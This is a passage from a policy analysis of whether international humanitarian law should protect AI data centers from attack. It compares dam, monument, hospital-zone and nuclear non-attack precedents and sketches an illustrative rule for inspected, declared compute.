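| Moss Landing battery fire, California, 2025 | More than half of a 1,200-megawatt-hour installation | About 1,200 people evacuated for a day |
| Sandoz fire, 1986 | Pesticides in firefighting water | 900 kilometers of the Rhine |
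| Kakhovka dam, 2023 | A reservoir of about 18 cubic kilometers | About 600 square kilometers flooded, at least dozens killed |
| Chernobyl reactor, 1986 | Radioactive material from one reactor | A 30-kilometer exclusion zone, about 116,000 people evacuated that year |

Attacking an ordinary data center would not cause the severe civilian losses that Article 56 requires for protection. The resulting pollution would also fall far short of the "widespread, long-term and severe" environmental damage that Articles 35 and 55 of the Protocol prohibit. The proportionality rule already requires an attacker to count any injuries that toxic smoke is likely to cause to people nearby.

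Article 56 may already protect data centers next to nuclear power stations, though only because of the reactor. The article also covers military objectives near a station, so if such a data center became a military objective, an enemy could not attack it where that might cause a dangerous release. Amazon has a campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear station in Pennsylvania, but the United States is not bound by the article.

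The ICRC would extend the rules on dangerous forces to chemical plants and oil refineries, which have a much stronger claim to special protection than data centers do. In 1984 a leak of about 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It would be odd to give data centers special protection because of their batteries while leaving such plants with only ordinary protection.

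### When stopping the machines ends the danger

Destroying a dam creates a danger by releasing the water it holds back. For people who fear advanced AI, destroying a data center's chips may instead end a danger, because an AI system is dangerous while its chips are running. Immunity would then bar people from attacking a system that threatens them.

Scher and colleagues note that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centers as military facilities. Their own draft lets the sites stay near cities "despite their capacity for danger", because many modern data centers are already there and because, if a state broke the agreement, others could probably shut down its data centers without much collateral damage.

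This is a brief remark with no estimate behind it, and shutting down a data center need not hurt anyone nearby, whereas bombing it may kill people working inside. Collateral damage also depends on what else is in the building. The draft asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, mainly to make verification easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also favors separation, because it allows enforcement without affecting other computing. In a mixed data center, a shutdown could cut off access to hospital records along with the AI.

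Destroying the chips does not always end the danger. Copies of a finished model may survive elsewhere, and a developer with a saved copy and enough spare chips can resume an interrupted training run. An attack could also make a model harder to control if it led the operator to move the model hurriedly to a site without inspectors. This scenario is speculative, but it is probably the closest a data center comes to releasing a dangerous force as a dam or reactor can.

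The objection is strongest against unconditional immunity. Destroying a declared facility would remove little of the feared danger if inspectors have good evidence that it runs only permitted models, but if they find a banned training run, one of the main reasons for sparing it disappears. Compliance would therefore matter more than it does under Article 56, which protects a nuclear power station even if its owner has broken other agreements.

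### Civilian dependence and Article 54

Loss of services is a better humanitarian argument for protecting data centers than pollution. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on objects "indispensable to the survival of the civilian population". It lists food, crops, livestock, drinking water installations and irrigation works, but the words "such as" leave the list open, so a data center could in principle qualify without an amendment.

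The ban applies only when the attacker's purpose is to deny the objects to civilians or the enemy for their value as sustenance. An attacker who bombs a cloud hub to stop a military targeting model has a different purpose. The ban also does not cover objects that directly support military action. Even then, an attack may not leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away. A similar limit could suit data centers, because it would protect civilians from the worst consequences of an attack even when an army is using the facility.

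Zhou, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* (2026) that the protection of indispensable objects must include the data and digital infrastructure they need to function, but does not say how this would work in practice. If a city's drinking water system cannot run without software in a particular data center, the data center arguably shares the water system's protection. But many utilities control their pumps from their own premises and may use the cloud only for billing, so the argument probably covers few data centers.

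States have also linked digital systems to Articles 54 and 56. The 2024 International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent adopted a resolution (reproduced in the ICRC's online casebook) expressing concern about cyber harm to systems that are part of indispensable objects or of works containing dangerous forces. That would cover the computers that operate a dam's gates, but it does not put a data center in the same category as the dam.

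Hospitals and emergency services have a stronger claim than payment companies. SMEX warns that a hospital without access to patient records could make medication errors or miss surgeries, and that patients could die as a result. A city that cannot dispatch ambulances faces a similar danger within minutes. Medical services already have special protection, and Zhou notes that this protection is widely recognized to cover the data they rely on. It is less clear that protecting a hospital's records would protect an entire building that also contains an army's servers.

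Most people can manage for a few days without electronic payments, and companies may restore them quickly. *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) reports that the Gulf delivery and taxi company Careem had restored its services within 48 hours of the March strikes. An outage lasting weeks in a country that had almost stopped using cash would be much closer to the situations Article 54 addresses.

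On this reasoning, a regional cloud hub may deserve extra protection, but a remote training campus does not, because stopping a training run does not shut down hospitals. A site that runs finished models for the public falls in between, and its case will get stronger if hospitals come to depend on those models. Separating AI chips from other computers makes declared facilities easier to inspect, but it also removes ordinary civilian services from them, so the sites that are easiest to inspect may have the weakest humanitarian case for immunity.

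### Keeping declared sites visible

An inspection agreement provides a reason to protect training campuses, including remote ones, because a government that fears losing the sites it declares may hide others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests early agreements against secrecy and raises the possibility of an international ban on data centers in bunkers or on submarines. A state might accept such a ban more readily if the law protected its exposed sites. But the paper favors openness partly because it would help states threaten sabotage, and legal protection would prohibit that sabotage.

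Article 56 protects dams for the sake of the people downstream, whether or not the warring parties have any other agreement. Protecting a declared training site would serve a different purpose. It would benefit everyone who might be harmed by a secret AI race, but only while the agreement on declaring sites was working.

An agreement restricting AI training might not last long in a war between the United States and China. Inspectors could leave, and each government would suspect the other of resuming banned training. Protecting declared facilities from attack is more likely to preserve the agreement in a smaller war, such as one between two members whose facilities inspectors could still visit. Protection might also deter a state outside the agreement from attacking these facilities, if that state had separately accepted their immunity.

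This reason covers the facilities that inspectors need to see. A cloud hub would qualify only if it contained declared AI chips, even if millions of people relied on its other services. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests almost the opposite, that states coordinate to avoid damaging data centers that merely run AI services for consumers, while leaving threatening AI projects open to sabotage. It also recommends putting data centers in remote places, as the superpowers did with missile silos. That would reduce civilian harm but make an attack easier to justify.

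### Keeping a war from spreading

An army may rely on data centers in a neutral country. UNIDIR warns that its enemy could feel compelled to strike them, which might spread the war. Signs of this risk have already appeared outside the main war zones. CEOBS describes an attempted arson attack at a data center in Vilnius, Lithuania, on October 18, which some reports claimed Russia had commissioned. Starlink satellite equipment was the more likely target, but even minor sabotage in Lithuania could have wider consequences because the country is a member of NATO.

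A new immunity would add little protection for neutral countries. Belligerents must already respect neutral territory, and the United Nations Charter restricts the use of force. The 1907 Hague rules also allow a neutral state to let belligerents use its telegraph and telephone cables. It is unclear whether that permission extends to cloud computing, because a company that runs an army's targeting model does much more than carry the army's messages.

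Strikes on the largest American or Chinese training campuses pose a different risk, that of nuclear escalation. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and either government might see the loss of its main AI sites as an attempt to weaken it permanently. This is a reason to protect a small number of campuses, but it does not apply to most regional cloud hubs.

The escalation argument is also difficult to limit to AI. An attack on an early-warning radar could alarm a nuclear power more than an attack on a data center, but the law of armed conflict does not make such radars immune. If avoiding escalation were enough to justify special protection, states would have to consider protecting some of the most valuable military targets. A negotiated promise about a few named sites would be easier to limit than a general rule.

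### Who has asked for new protection

Most of the people and organizations calling for better protection do not propose immunity for data centers that armies use. SMEX comes closest, saying that data centers "should not be considered lawful targets". But it also wants governments, operators and tenants to take precautions to keep them from becoming lawful targets, including strictly separating military and civilian uses. SMEX therefore accepts that military use can make a data center a target. Inverarity, a researcher at the Open Data Institute, calls more broadly for an international legal framework to safeguard data centers and seabed cables.

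An older campaign seeks to limit cyberattacks. Microsoft proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017, and the German Council on Foreign Relations suggested in 2023 that states make bilateral declarations not to attack selected infrastructure. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, propose a narrower global treaty. They emphasize duties to improve security and cooperate more than a ban on attacks, which they expect some governments to resist. Their treaty would not address bombing.

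The objections they consider would also arise for data centers:

- States may never agree on what counts as critical infrastructure. Pawlak and Géry reply that a treaty could define it by the effects of a failure, although a ban on attacks would need more precise wording than a duty to improve security.
- A list might make everything outside it look like a permitted target. They answer that existing law would continue to protect unlisted objects.
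- States might list too much. They expect the cost of regulation to discourage this, since every listed operator needs oversight. Under an earlier European Union directive, most members identified fewer than 500 operators of essential services, but Finland identified almost 11,000.

The Finnish figure makes the last reply less reassuring. A state at war would value immunity from bombing much more than a place on a cybersecurity list, so it would be more tempted to list too many sites. Inspections might discourage this, but only if the state had to pay for them or accept intrusive checks at every site.

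The ICRC has asked for practical measures within existing law. Its *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) warns of a heightened threat of cyber and physical attacks on data centers. It calls on states to separate military from civilian infrastructure, physically or technically, as far as feasible, but does not propose a special status. According to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, the ICRC has also asked United Nations working groups to examine better protection for civilian digital infrastructure, including data centers.

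Governments are taking a similar approach. In April 2026, Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC published draft guidance on applying existing law to digital technology in war. The ICRC's *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026) announced broader guidance in November, ahead of a conference in Jordan in December. The stated aim is to strengthen respect for existing law.

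The legal status of data is unsettled, and UNIDIR (2026) finds that states also disagree about which cyber operations count as attacks. A new rule could avoid both disputes by covering only missiles, drones and other physical weapons, since bombing a building is an attack under any interpretation of the law.

The main argument against protecting every data center is that some have military value. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) considers it unsatisfactory to ignore military use just because civilians rely on the same infrastructure. The Intercept suggests that server farms may now have the same status as factories that build bombs and warplanes. Protecting every data center would also give armies a reason to move their work into civilian clouds.

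Buzatu also rejects the opposite approach of treating a commercial data center as military whenever it performs any militarily relevant function. She proposes separating military and civilian workloads as far as feasible and starting a process like the one that produced the Montreux Document, a 2008 statement on private military companies that created no new legal obligations. Such a process could set standards for auditing shared data centers, but an enemy would still have to trust the audits.

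## Earlier bargains that exchanged openness for immunity

States have promised several times not to attack a place if its owner kept soldiers out, disclosed its location or let outsiders check it. These promises cover monuments, hospitals and nuclear sites, but not computers. The agreement with the best record is between India and Pakistan, and it involves no inspections. Israel and the United States have bombed nuclear sites that international inspectors were visiting regularly.

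### The Hague register of monuments

The 1954 Hague Convention protects important cultural property in war, but an army may set this protection aside when military necessity "imperatively requires" it. The treaty's text, in the UN's *Convention for the Protection of Cultural Property* (1954), reserves a stronger status, called special protection, for a limited number of refuges that shelter movable works of art, "centres containing monuments" and other immovable property of very great importance.

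The owner must not use the site for military purposes. Even moving soldiers or military supplies through a historic center breaks this condition, although armed guards and ordinary police may stay. The site must also be at an "adequate distance" from any large industrial center and from important military objectives such as airfields, ports, main railway lines and defense plants. The Convention gives no figure for this distance, and it exempts refuges from the requirement if bombs would probably not damage them.

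Many great monuments are in old cities with a port or railway station, so they fail the distance test. Under Article 8(5), a state can still register such a monument if it promises not to use the nearby military objective during a war. If the objective is a port, station or airfield, the state must divert all traffic away from it and prepare the diversion in peacetime. When Vatican City joined the register in 1960, Italy promised not to use the Via Aurelia, a main road beside it, for military purposes. Immunity can therefore depend on giving up the use of something outside the protected site.

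To register a site, a state applies to the director-general of UNESCO, the United Nations cultural agency, who sends the application to every other party. The other parties have four months to object, and may argue only that the site is not cultural property or does not meet the conditions. Arbitrators can settle the dispute. If a state refuses arbitration, the objection succeeds only if two-thirds of the parties voting support it. If the applicant goes to war before the process is finished, the director-general registers the site provisionally.

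The limits on objections did not stop states from objecting for political reasons. In 1972 Cambodia applied to register Angkor and other sites, but several states objected because they did not recognize its government, and the application failed.

International checks begin only when war breaks out. The government that owns the site must then mark it with three blue-and-white shields and open it to international control. The government and the neutral states that represent its enemies' interests jointly choose a commissioner-general to oversee this. The commissioner-general can investigate and send inspectors only with the government's consent, so a government hiding troops in a cathedral could refuse a visit. The commissioner-general must also respect the military situation as the government describes it.

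The protection can end in two ways. If the owner breaks its promises, the enemy need not respect the site while the violation lasts, though it should first ask the owner to stop, if possible. The enemy may also withdraw immunity in "exceptional cases of unavoidable military necessity", even if the owner has done nothing wrong, but only the commander of a division or larger force can make that decision. A state that withdraws from the Convention during a war remains bound by it until hostilities end.

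The register has stayed very short, and for decades it contained only Vatican City and a few refuges in Austria, West Germany and the Netherlands, until Mexico added nine archaeological sites in 2015. The Antiquities Coalition (2019), an American group that campaigns against looting, describes special protection as largely dormant. None of the registered sites appears to have been in a war zone, so no one knows whether the status would restrain an attacker. The distance rule is probably one reason so few sites are registered, and a similar rule would exclude many data centers because they are often in or near large cities.

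### Enhanced protection without the distance rule

The Second Protocol to the Hague Convention, adopted in 1999, created a separate status called enhanced protection, which has no distance rule. The site must be of the greatest importance for humanity, and domestic law must already give it the highest level of protection. The state that controls it must also declare that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. A committee of twelve member states decides on applications.

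The new status also removes the general exception for military necessity. A site loses its immunity only if the committee suspends or cancels the status, or for as long as the site's use makes it a military objective. In the second case, an attack must be the only feasible way to end that use. The order must come from the highest operational level of command, after a warning and a reasonable time to correct the problem, unless immediate self-defense makes this impossible. An owner that keeps its promise therefore keeps its immunity, even if the enemy has a strong military reason to destroy the site. Attacking a listed site and using one to support military action are both crimes.

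The Antiquities Coalition considers this system the best combination of easy access, strong protection and practical effect in international law. States have used it more than the old register, and its list now includes dozens of sites.

Ukraine and Lebanon asked for emergency listings while under attack. The committee gave provisional protection to 20 Ukrainian sites in September 2023 and 34 Lebanese sites in November 2024. But neither Russia nor Israel has joined the Second Protocol, so their forces owed these sites only the basic protection of the 1954 Convention. In June 2025 the blast from a Russian attack damaged St. Sophia's Cathedral in Kyiv, one of the listed sites, though this does not prove that Russia aimed at it. The listings may have drawn attention to the sites, but they were not a bargain, because Russia and Israel had promised nothing in return.

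### Zones that both sides accept

Demilitarized zones under Article 60 of Additional Protocol I require the enemy's agreement. The parties decide how many zones to create and whether to have outside supervision. The side that controls a zone must remove its troops and mobile weapons and make no hostile use of fixed military installations, and neither the authorities nor the population may commit acts of hostility. All activity linked to the military effort must also stop. This covers more than combat, so an arms factory inside the zone would presumably have to close. In return, neither side may extend its military operations into the zone. Deliberately attacking a zone can be a grave breach of the Protocol if the attack kills or seriously injures people.

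Srebrenica is the best-known failure. In May 1993, during the war in Bosnia, government and Bosnian Serb commanders signed an agreement that made the town a demilitarized zone and referred to Article 60. United Nations peacekeepers were to collect the defenders' weapons, and the Serb forces were to withdraw units that threatened the town. The defenders kept some of their weapons and launched raids from the zone. The Serb forces obstructed supplies and did not withdraw as promised. In July 1995 they captured Srebrenica from a lightly armed Dutch battalion and murdered about 8,000 men and boys. The peacekeepers could see that both sides were breaking the agreement, but they could not enforce it against an army that wanted the territory.

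Hospital and safety zones under Article 14 of the Fourth Geneva Convention shelter the wounded, the sick, the elderly, young children and some mothers. States can use a draft agreement for these zones, which is annexed to the Convention. The draft is the closest precedent for exchanging inspection for immunity.

Under the draft, a zone must cover only a small part of the country and be far from military objectives and large industrial sites. Its roads and railways may not carry soldiers or military supplies, even in transit. The enemy can refuse to recognize a zone that does not meet the conditions, or can make recognition depend on inspection. The inspectors have free access at all times and may live in the zone. If they find a violation, they inform the enemy and give the owner five days to correct it. If the owner does nothing, the enemy may declare that it is no longer bound.

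The procedure is well designed, but states have rarely, if ever, used it to set up zones in advance. Small improvised zones have been more common, usually with the ICRC's help. In December 1971, near the end of Bangladesh's war of independence, the ICRC ran a neutral zone at a hotel in Dhaka. In June 1982, shortly before the Argentine surrender in the Falkland Islands, Britain and Argentina agreed on one around the cathedral in Stanley. Both zones were needed only briefly, and the armies involved had little to gain by attacking a building full of civilians.

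### India and Pakistan's secret lists

Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak, an unfinished research reactor in Iraq, made Pakistan fear that India would attack its uranium enrichment plant near Islamabad. In 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would respond to such an attack by bombing nuclear sites in Mumbai (Mehmood 2024, *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack*). In December 1985 the two countries' leaders publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. They turned the promise into a treaty three years later, with encouragement from the Reagan administration.

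The treaty, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), has three articles. Each country must refrain from any action "aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" a nuclear installation in the other. On January 1 each year, they must tell each other the latitude and longitude of their installations. The third article deals with ratification.

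The ban covers far more than Article 56 does, including research reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories and stores of radioactive material, whether civilian or military. Akhtar and Neog (2024), in *Through the Sands of Time*, also point out that it is unconditional, so no use of a site can remove its protection. The United States objected that Article 56 would protect a power station producing plutonium for weapons. That would not have troubled India or Pakistan, because both had secret weapons programs they wanted to protect.

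The owner reveals little. Only the lists from 1999 are public, and they give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds. One minute of latitude is nearly 2 kilometers, and the point given need not be the site's exact position. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere within 3 to 6 kilometers of that point. A 6-kilometer radius covers about 113 square kilometers, three-quarters the size of Washington, DC. For some sensitive sites, the lists give only a nearby town. An air force can use the lists to avoid these areas, but they are not precise enough to aim a missile. The proposed register of AI chips would reveal much more, because it would include locations and serial numbers.

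Nobody checks the lists. During the negotiations Pakistan wanted a clause requiring regular contacts about how the agreement was working. India suspected it would lead to mutual inspections, and Pakistan dropped it in 1988. Mehmood argues that each government may leave out any site it wants to keep secret. That interpretation is convenient for both sides but hard to reconcile with the text, which refers to each country's "nuclear installations and facilities" and mentions no exceptions. In 1992 anonymous Pakistani officials told a journalist that India's first list was incomplete. Neither government has publicly accused the other of breaking this part of the agreement.

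Some analysts consider the agreement mostly symbolic. Toby Dalton, a nuclear policy expert, argues that satellites make the lists obsolete, and others argue that the fear of nuclear retaliation would protect the sites anyway. Mehmood replies that satellite images don't commit either country to restraint. He also credits the agreement with letting both countries relax the air defenses around their nuclear sites and with requiring commanders to get political approval before attacking one. Some of this is guesswork, such as his presumption that both armies load the listed coordinates into their weapons as places to avoid, and he acknowledges that outsiders cannot see their war plans.

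India and Pakistan have never extended the agreement. India proposed in 1994 and 1998 that it also protect cities and economic centers. Pakistan has weaker conventional forces and relies on the threat of nuclear strikes, including against such targets, to deter an invasion. Protecting cities would therefore have weakened mainly Pakistan's deterrent, whereas the existing agreement left both countries' deterrents intact. In 1994 Pakistan asked India in return to move troops, long-range artillery and strike aircraft away from major population centers, but India did not agree.

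### The test of May 2025

The agreement survived the Kargil war of 1999 and the air clashes of 2019, but the four days of fighting in May 2025 tested it more severely. India struck air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, as reported in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026).

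Social media users soon claimed that India had hit Kirana Hills, a site near Sargodha that reportedly houses nuclear installations. Air Marshal A.K. Bharti, who ran India's air operations, denied it on May 12. According to The Wire, he thanked the questioner for telling him the site had nuclear installations. According to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025), the IAEA then found no sign of a radiation release from any Pakistani nuclear facility, though that does not settle whether something hit the hills.

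Fifteen months later, General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defense staff, gave a different account, saying that India had sent a loitering munition, a drone that circles while it searches for a target, to find radars near Sargodha. The drone found none and came down. The Week's *Did India target Pakistan's Kirana Hills nuclear facility during Operation Sindoor?* (2026) reports that the drone "may have" hit the Kirana Hills facility by accident. The New Indian Express' *Low on fuel, Indian Harop accidentally hit Pak’s Kirana Hills nuke facility* (2026) presents the hit as a fact.

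If Chauhan is right, India probably did not break the agreement, which prohibits only actions *aimed* at nuclear installations. But the lists did not prevent the accident. Whether Pakistan had listed Kirana Hills is not publicly known. If it had, India's planners either did not program the drone to avoid the area or could not control where it came down. An accidental hit on a reactor or a fuel store could have been far more serious.

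India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations and facilities on January 1, 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (2026). News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that it was the 35th consecutive exchange.

No one has confirmed a deliberate attack by India or Pakistan on the other's nuclear installations since 1988. It is hard to know how much credit the agreement deserves, because both countries have nuclear weapons, and an attack near Islamabad or Mumbai could contaminate a large city and provoke retaliation. In May 2025 India also had little reason to bomb a reactor, since its targets included radars and air bases. Fear of retaliation was the main reason for restraint, but the agreement probably made restraint easier because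 each side knew the other had accepted the same limit.

### The Pelindaba Treaty and the IAEA resolutions

The Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, entered into force in 2009 and contains a similar ban. In Article 11, each party promises not to take, assist or encourage any action aimed at an armed attack "by conventional or other means" on nuclear installations in the zone, as quoted in *Legal Protection for Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*, a policy brief from the South African Institute of International Affairs.

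The Treaty of Pelindaba is closer than the India-Pakistan agreement to an exchange of openness for immunity, because its members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear activities. The immunity does not depend on the results of those inspections, and it covers every nuclear installation in the zone without a list. But only the African members promise, under Article 11, not to attack these installations. The treaty's protocols ask the nuclear powers not to use or test nuclear weapons in the zone, but do not ask them to refrain from bombing a reactor with conventional weapons. Article 11 has not been seriously tested. Africa's only operating nuclear power station is in South Africa, and none of its neighbors has shown any interest in attacking it.

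After the Osirak strike, diplomats also tried to negotiate a worldwide ban on attacking nuclear facilities. Akhtar and Neog describe draft provisions from the Conference on Disarmament in the early 1980s, including a version specifically for facilities under IAEA safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the agency uses to check that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons. This version would have linked immunity to inspection, but the talks went no further.

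The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states sit, has passed resolutions on attacks against nuclear facilities. A 1985 resolution declared that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the United Nations Charter and international law. A 1987 resolution noted the urgency of an international agreement on such attacks. In 1990 the conference added that an attack on a safeguarded facility would require the UN Security Council to act immediately. These resolutions express the views of many governments but are not binding. In September 2025 Iran and several other states proposed a new resolution against attacks on safeguarded sites, then withdrew it before a vote.

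### Attacks on inspected nuclear sites

Iraq's Osirak reactor was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it on June 7, 1981. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors had visited the site. Israel argued that inspections could not stop Iraq from eventually building a bomb. The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack and called it a serious threat to the whole safeguards system, but imposed no sanctions.

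Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor may have backfired. Mehmood cites research suggesting that it accelerated Iraq's efforts to get nuclear weapons, and Iraq did much of that work in secret after the attack. If so, bombing a visible site encouraged the concealment that inspections were meant to prevent.

Iran's main enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, were also under safeguards in June 2025. On June 12 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and on June 22 the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a nuclear complex at Isfahan. The Security Council met but passed no resolution condemning the attacks, despite the 1990 resolution's language on immediate action. Inspectors had documented Iran's enrichment for years, and Iran's enemies could draw on their reports for evidence and arguments.

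The strikes also damaged the inspections. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. It could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Some inspectors later returned to Iran, but the agency had lost its continuous record of the material.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, they did not seem to hit nuclear sites at first. On March 2 the IAEA had no indication that any had been damaged, according to *IAEA no elevated radiation in countries around Iran* (2026), from the Dutch nuclear safety authority ANVS. But the fighting reached the Bushehr nuclear power station, which has one operating reactor. World Nuclear News' *'Projectile' hit 350 metres from Bushehr nuclear reactor* reports that an object struck near the reactor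 and that the IAEA had no details of what it was.

None of these attacks broke a promise to spare inspected sites. Iran and Iraq had accepted inspections under agreements with the IAEA, and Israel and the United States had promised nothing in return. But the attacks show that inspection alone does not create immunity. Inspectors living at Zaporizhzhia did not stop attacks there either, although *Protecting Nuclear Power Plants During War* (Weinthal and Bruch, 2023) found that the IAEA had taken on a growing role in protecting such sites.

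The record does not prove that inspection invites attack, because inspectors spend the most time on countries whose intentions worry other governments, and those countries are also the most likely to be bombed. Secrecy did not protect Syria's reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007 before any inspector had seen it. A clean inspection report might still help a state whose enemies are undecided about attacking, but when Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, its leaders were more worried about what Iraq would do later than about what inspectors could find at the time.

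### Which features went with restraint

| Precedent | What the owner gives up | Protection, and how it ends | Who checks | Sites | Record in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hague special protection | Military use of the site, and sometimes of a nearby port or station | Immunity until misuse or unavoidable military necessity | International officials in wartime, with the owner's consent | Very few | No real test |
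| Enhanced protection | Military use of the site | Immunity until use makes it a military objective, or the committee acts | Committee of twelve states | Dozens | Emergency listings did not bind Russia or Israel |
| Demilitarized zone | Troops, mobile weapons and all activity linked to the military effort | No military operations in the zone, until a serious breach | Whoever the parties choose | As agreed | Failed at Srebrenica |
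| Hospital zone | Military use of the zone and its transport links | Immunity until a violation goes uncorrected for five days | Resident inspectors, if the enemy asks | As agreed | Rarely used; improvised zones held briefly |
| India-Pakistan agreement | Approximate locations | No deliberate attack, without exceptions | Nobody | Secret lists | No confirmed deliberate attack; one possible accident |
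| Pelindaba Treaty | Nuclear weapons and some secrecy | No attack by members, without exceptions | IAEA | All installations in the zone | No serious test |
| IAEA safeguards and resolutions | Secrecy about nuclear material | Political support only | IAEA | Hundreds worldwide | Repeated attacks in Iraq and Iran |

Restraint was most common when both enemies had accepted the same rule and each had something to lose if the other broke it. India and Pakistan each have nuclear sites within the other's reach. Neither Israel nor the United States had promised not to attack Iran's sites, and Iran could not threaten them with equal damage. The United States and China would be closer to the case of India and Pakistan, since each has large data centers that the other could attack.

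These bargains were also easier to keep when an attack offered little military benefit or would have harmed the attacker. Bombing the cathedral in Stanley would have served little military purpose, and fallout from a Pakistani reactor could drift into India. These conditions are less likely to protect data centers, because destroying one can weaken an enemy's army and does not contaminate the attacker's territory.

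The India-Pakistan agreement is also unusually easy to apply. It protects reactors even if they support the enemy's forces, so a pilot does not have to decide whether they do. An immunity that depended on how a site was being used would be easier to dispute. But a state is unlikely to offer unconditional immunity to data centers that the enemy may be using to select targets, so a compute agreement would probably need conditions and someone to check that they are met.

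The precedents offer little evidence on how well such checks would work in a war. The hospital-zone draft has the most suitable procedure, with resident inspectors and a five-day deadline, but states have hardly used it. India and Pakistan have kept their agreement for more than three decades partly because it does not require them to admit inspectors.

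## What a rule for declared compute would have to say

A rule protecting declared compute would have to keep military work out of the protected halls, which would be the hardest thing for inspectors to check. They can count the chips and measure how heavily each one is used, but they can't tell from this whether the results go to a bank or an artillery unit.

No state has proposed such a rule, so the clauses in the table are an invented example. They borrow from the protections for dams, monuments and hospital zones, and the numbers are only illustrative.

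| Clause | What it would require | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | A separate building with at least 10 megawatts of AI chips, no other computing, and no military base around it | A state lists every office with a server, or shelters a base behind a data center |
| Declaration | Building outlines go to every party; chip registers and customer lists go only to inspectors | Accidental attacks, and a register that doubles as a target file |
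| Military work | No contracts with armed forces, intelligence agencies or weapons makers, and no tuning of models on military data | Immunity for chips that help an army fight |
| Monitoring | Resident inspectors from neutral states, with meters, network records and customer audits | False declarations |
| Requisition | The state gives up its right to take over the site in wartime | A civilian site that turns military on the first day of a war |
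| Marking | A sign on the roof and walls, and a digital certificate that inspectors renew | Mistaken identity |
| Air defense | Short-range weapons that fire only at objects approaching the site | A site that any cheap drone can disable, or one that serves as an air defense post |
| Warning | 24 hours if the site directly supports combat, five days for other breaches | Attacks based on a mistake or a pretext |
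| Loss and restoration | Only the misused building loses protection, until 30 days after inspectors confirm that the misuse has ended | Permanent loss for one breach, or an army that moves in and out at will |

### Which buildings could qualify

Ten megawatts can power about 6,700 H100 chips. A threshold on that scale keeps ordinary offices off the list. It also suits the available checks, since Baker and colleagues designed their checks for large clusters.

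The siting conditions come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which proposes keeping AI chips apart from other computers and away from sensitive military facilities. Other power-intensive work in the same building would make the building's electricity use hard to interpret. On a military base, inspectors might see secrets unrelated to AI, which would give the host a reason to keep them out. Scher and Thiergart proposed these conditions in 2024 for verification, but a data center outside a base is also less likely to be hit by a missile meant for the base.

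Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of both proposals "High", meaning only that they know of no major technological obstacle, and estimate that the proposals would take one to two years to carry out. The ratings assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. Recent policy has moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025, the US Air Force offered companies land on five of its bases for AI data centers.

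The example does not require protected halls to be at a distance from ports, factories or railways, because such a rule helped keep the Hague register of monuments almost empty. Some protected halls would therefore stand close to lawful targets, and a bomb that missed its target could still hit them.

### What the owner would have to disclose

India and Pakistan can give the locations of their nuclear sites to within a few kilometers because most of those sites are isolated. A data center may share a street with a telephone exchange that an enemy is entitled to attack, so the enemy needs to know the outline of the building.

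Information about the inside of a facility is more sensitive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials or accredited auditors could check that exported chips are where they should be. Before a visit, the company would hand over a list of serial numbers and a facility layout or rack map. Inspectors need these documents to spot missing chips, but an attacker could use them to work out which hall matters most and which transformers feed it.

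Restricting the documents to inspectors helps only if the inspectors keep them secret. In 1999 newspapers revealed that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors from neutral states would reduce that risk, though they can still be bribed or hacked.

Companies also have trade secrets to protect, including their models, training data and customer lists. Scher and Thiergart describe a technique called cryptographic escrow, in which a party hands over its full declaration in encrypted form and later unlocks only selected parts. A data center could deposit its customer records this way every week. If an enemy accused it of hosting a targeting system in one hall during a particular week, it could open that hall's records for that week and keep the rest closed. The owner could not rewrite the records after the accusation,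 but it could have deposited false ones.

### How far armed forces rely on commercial AI

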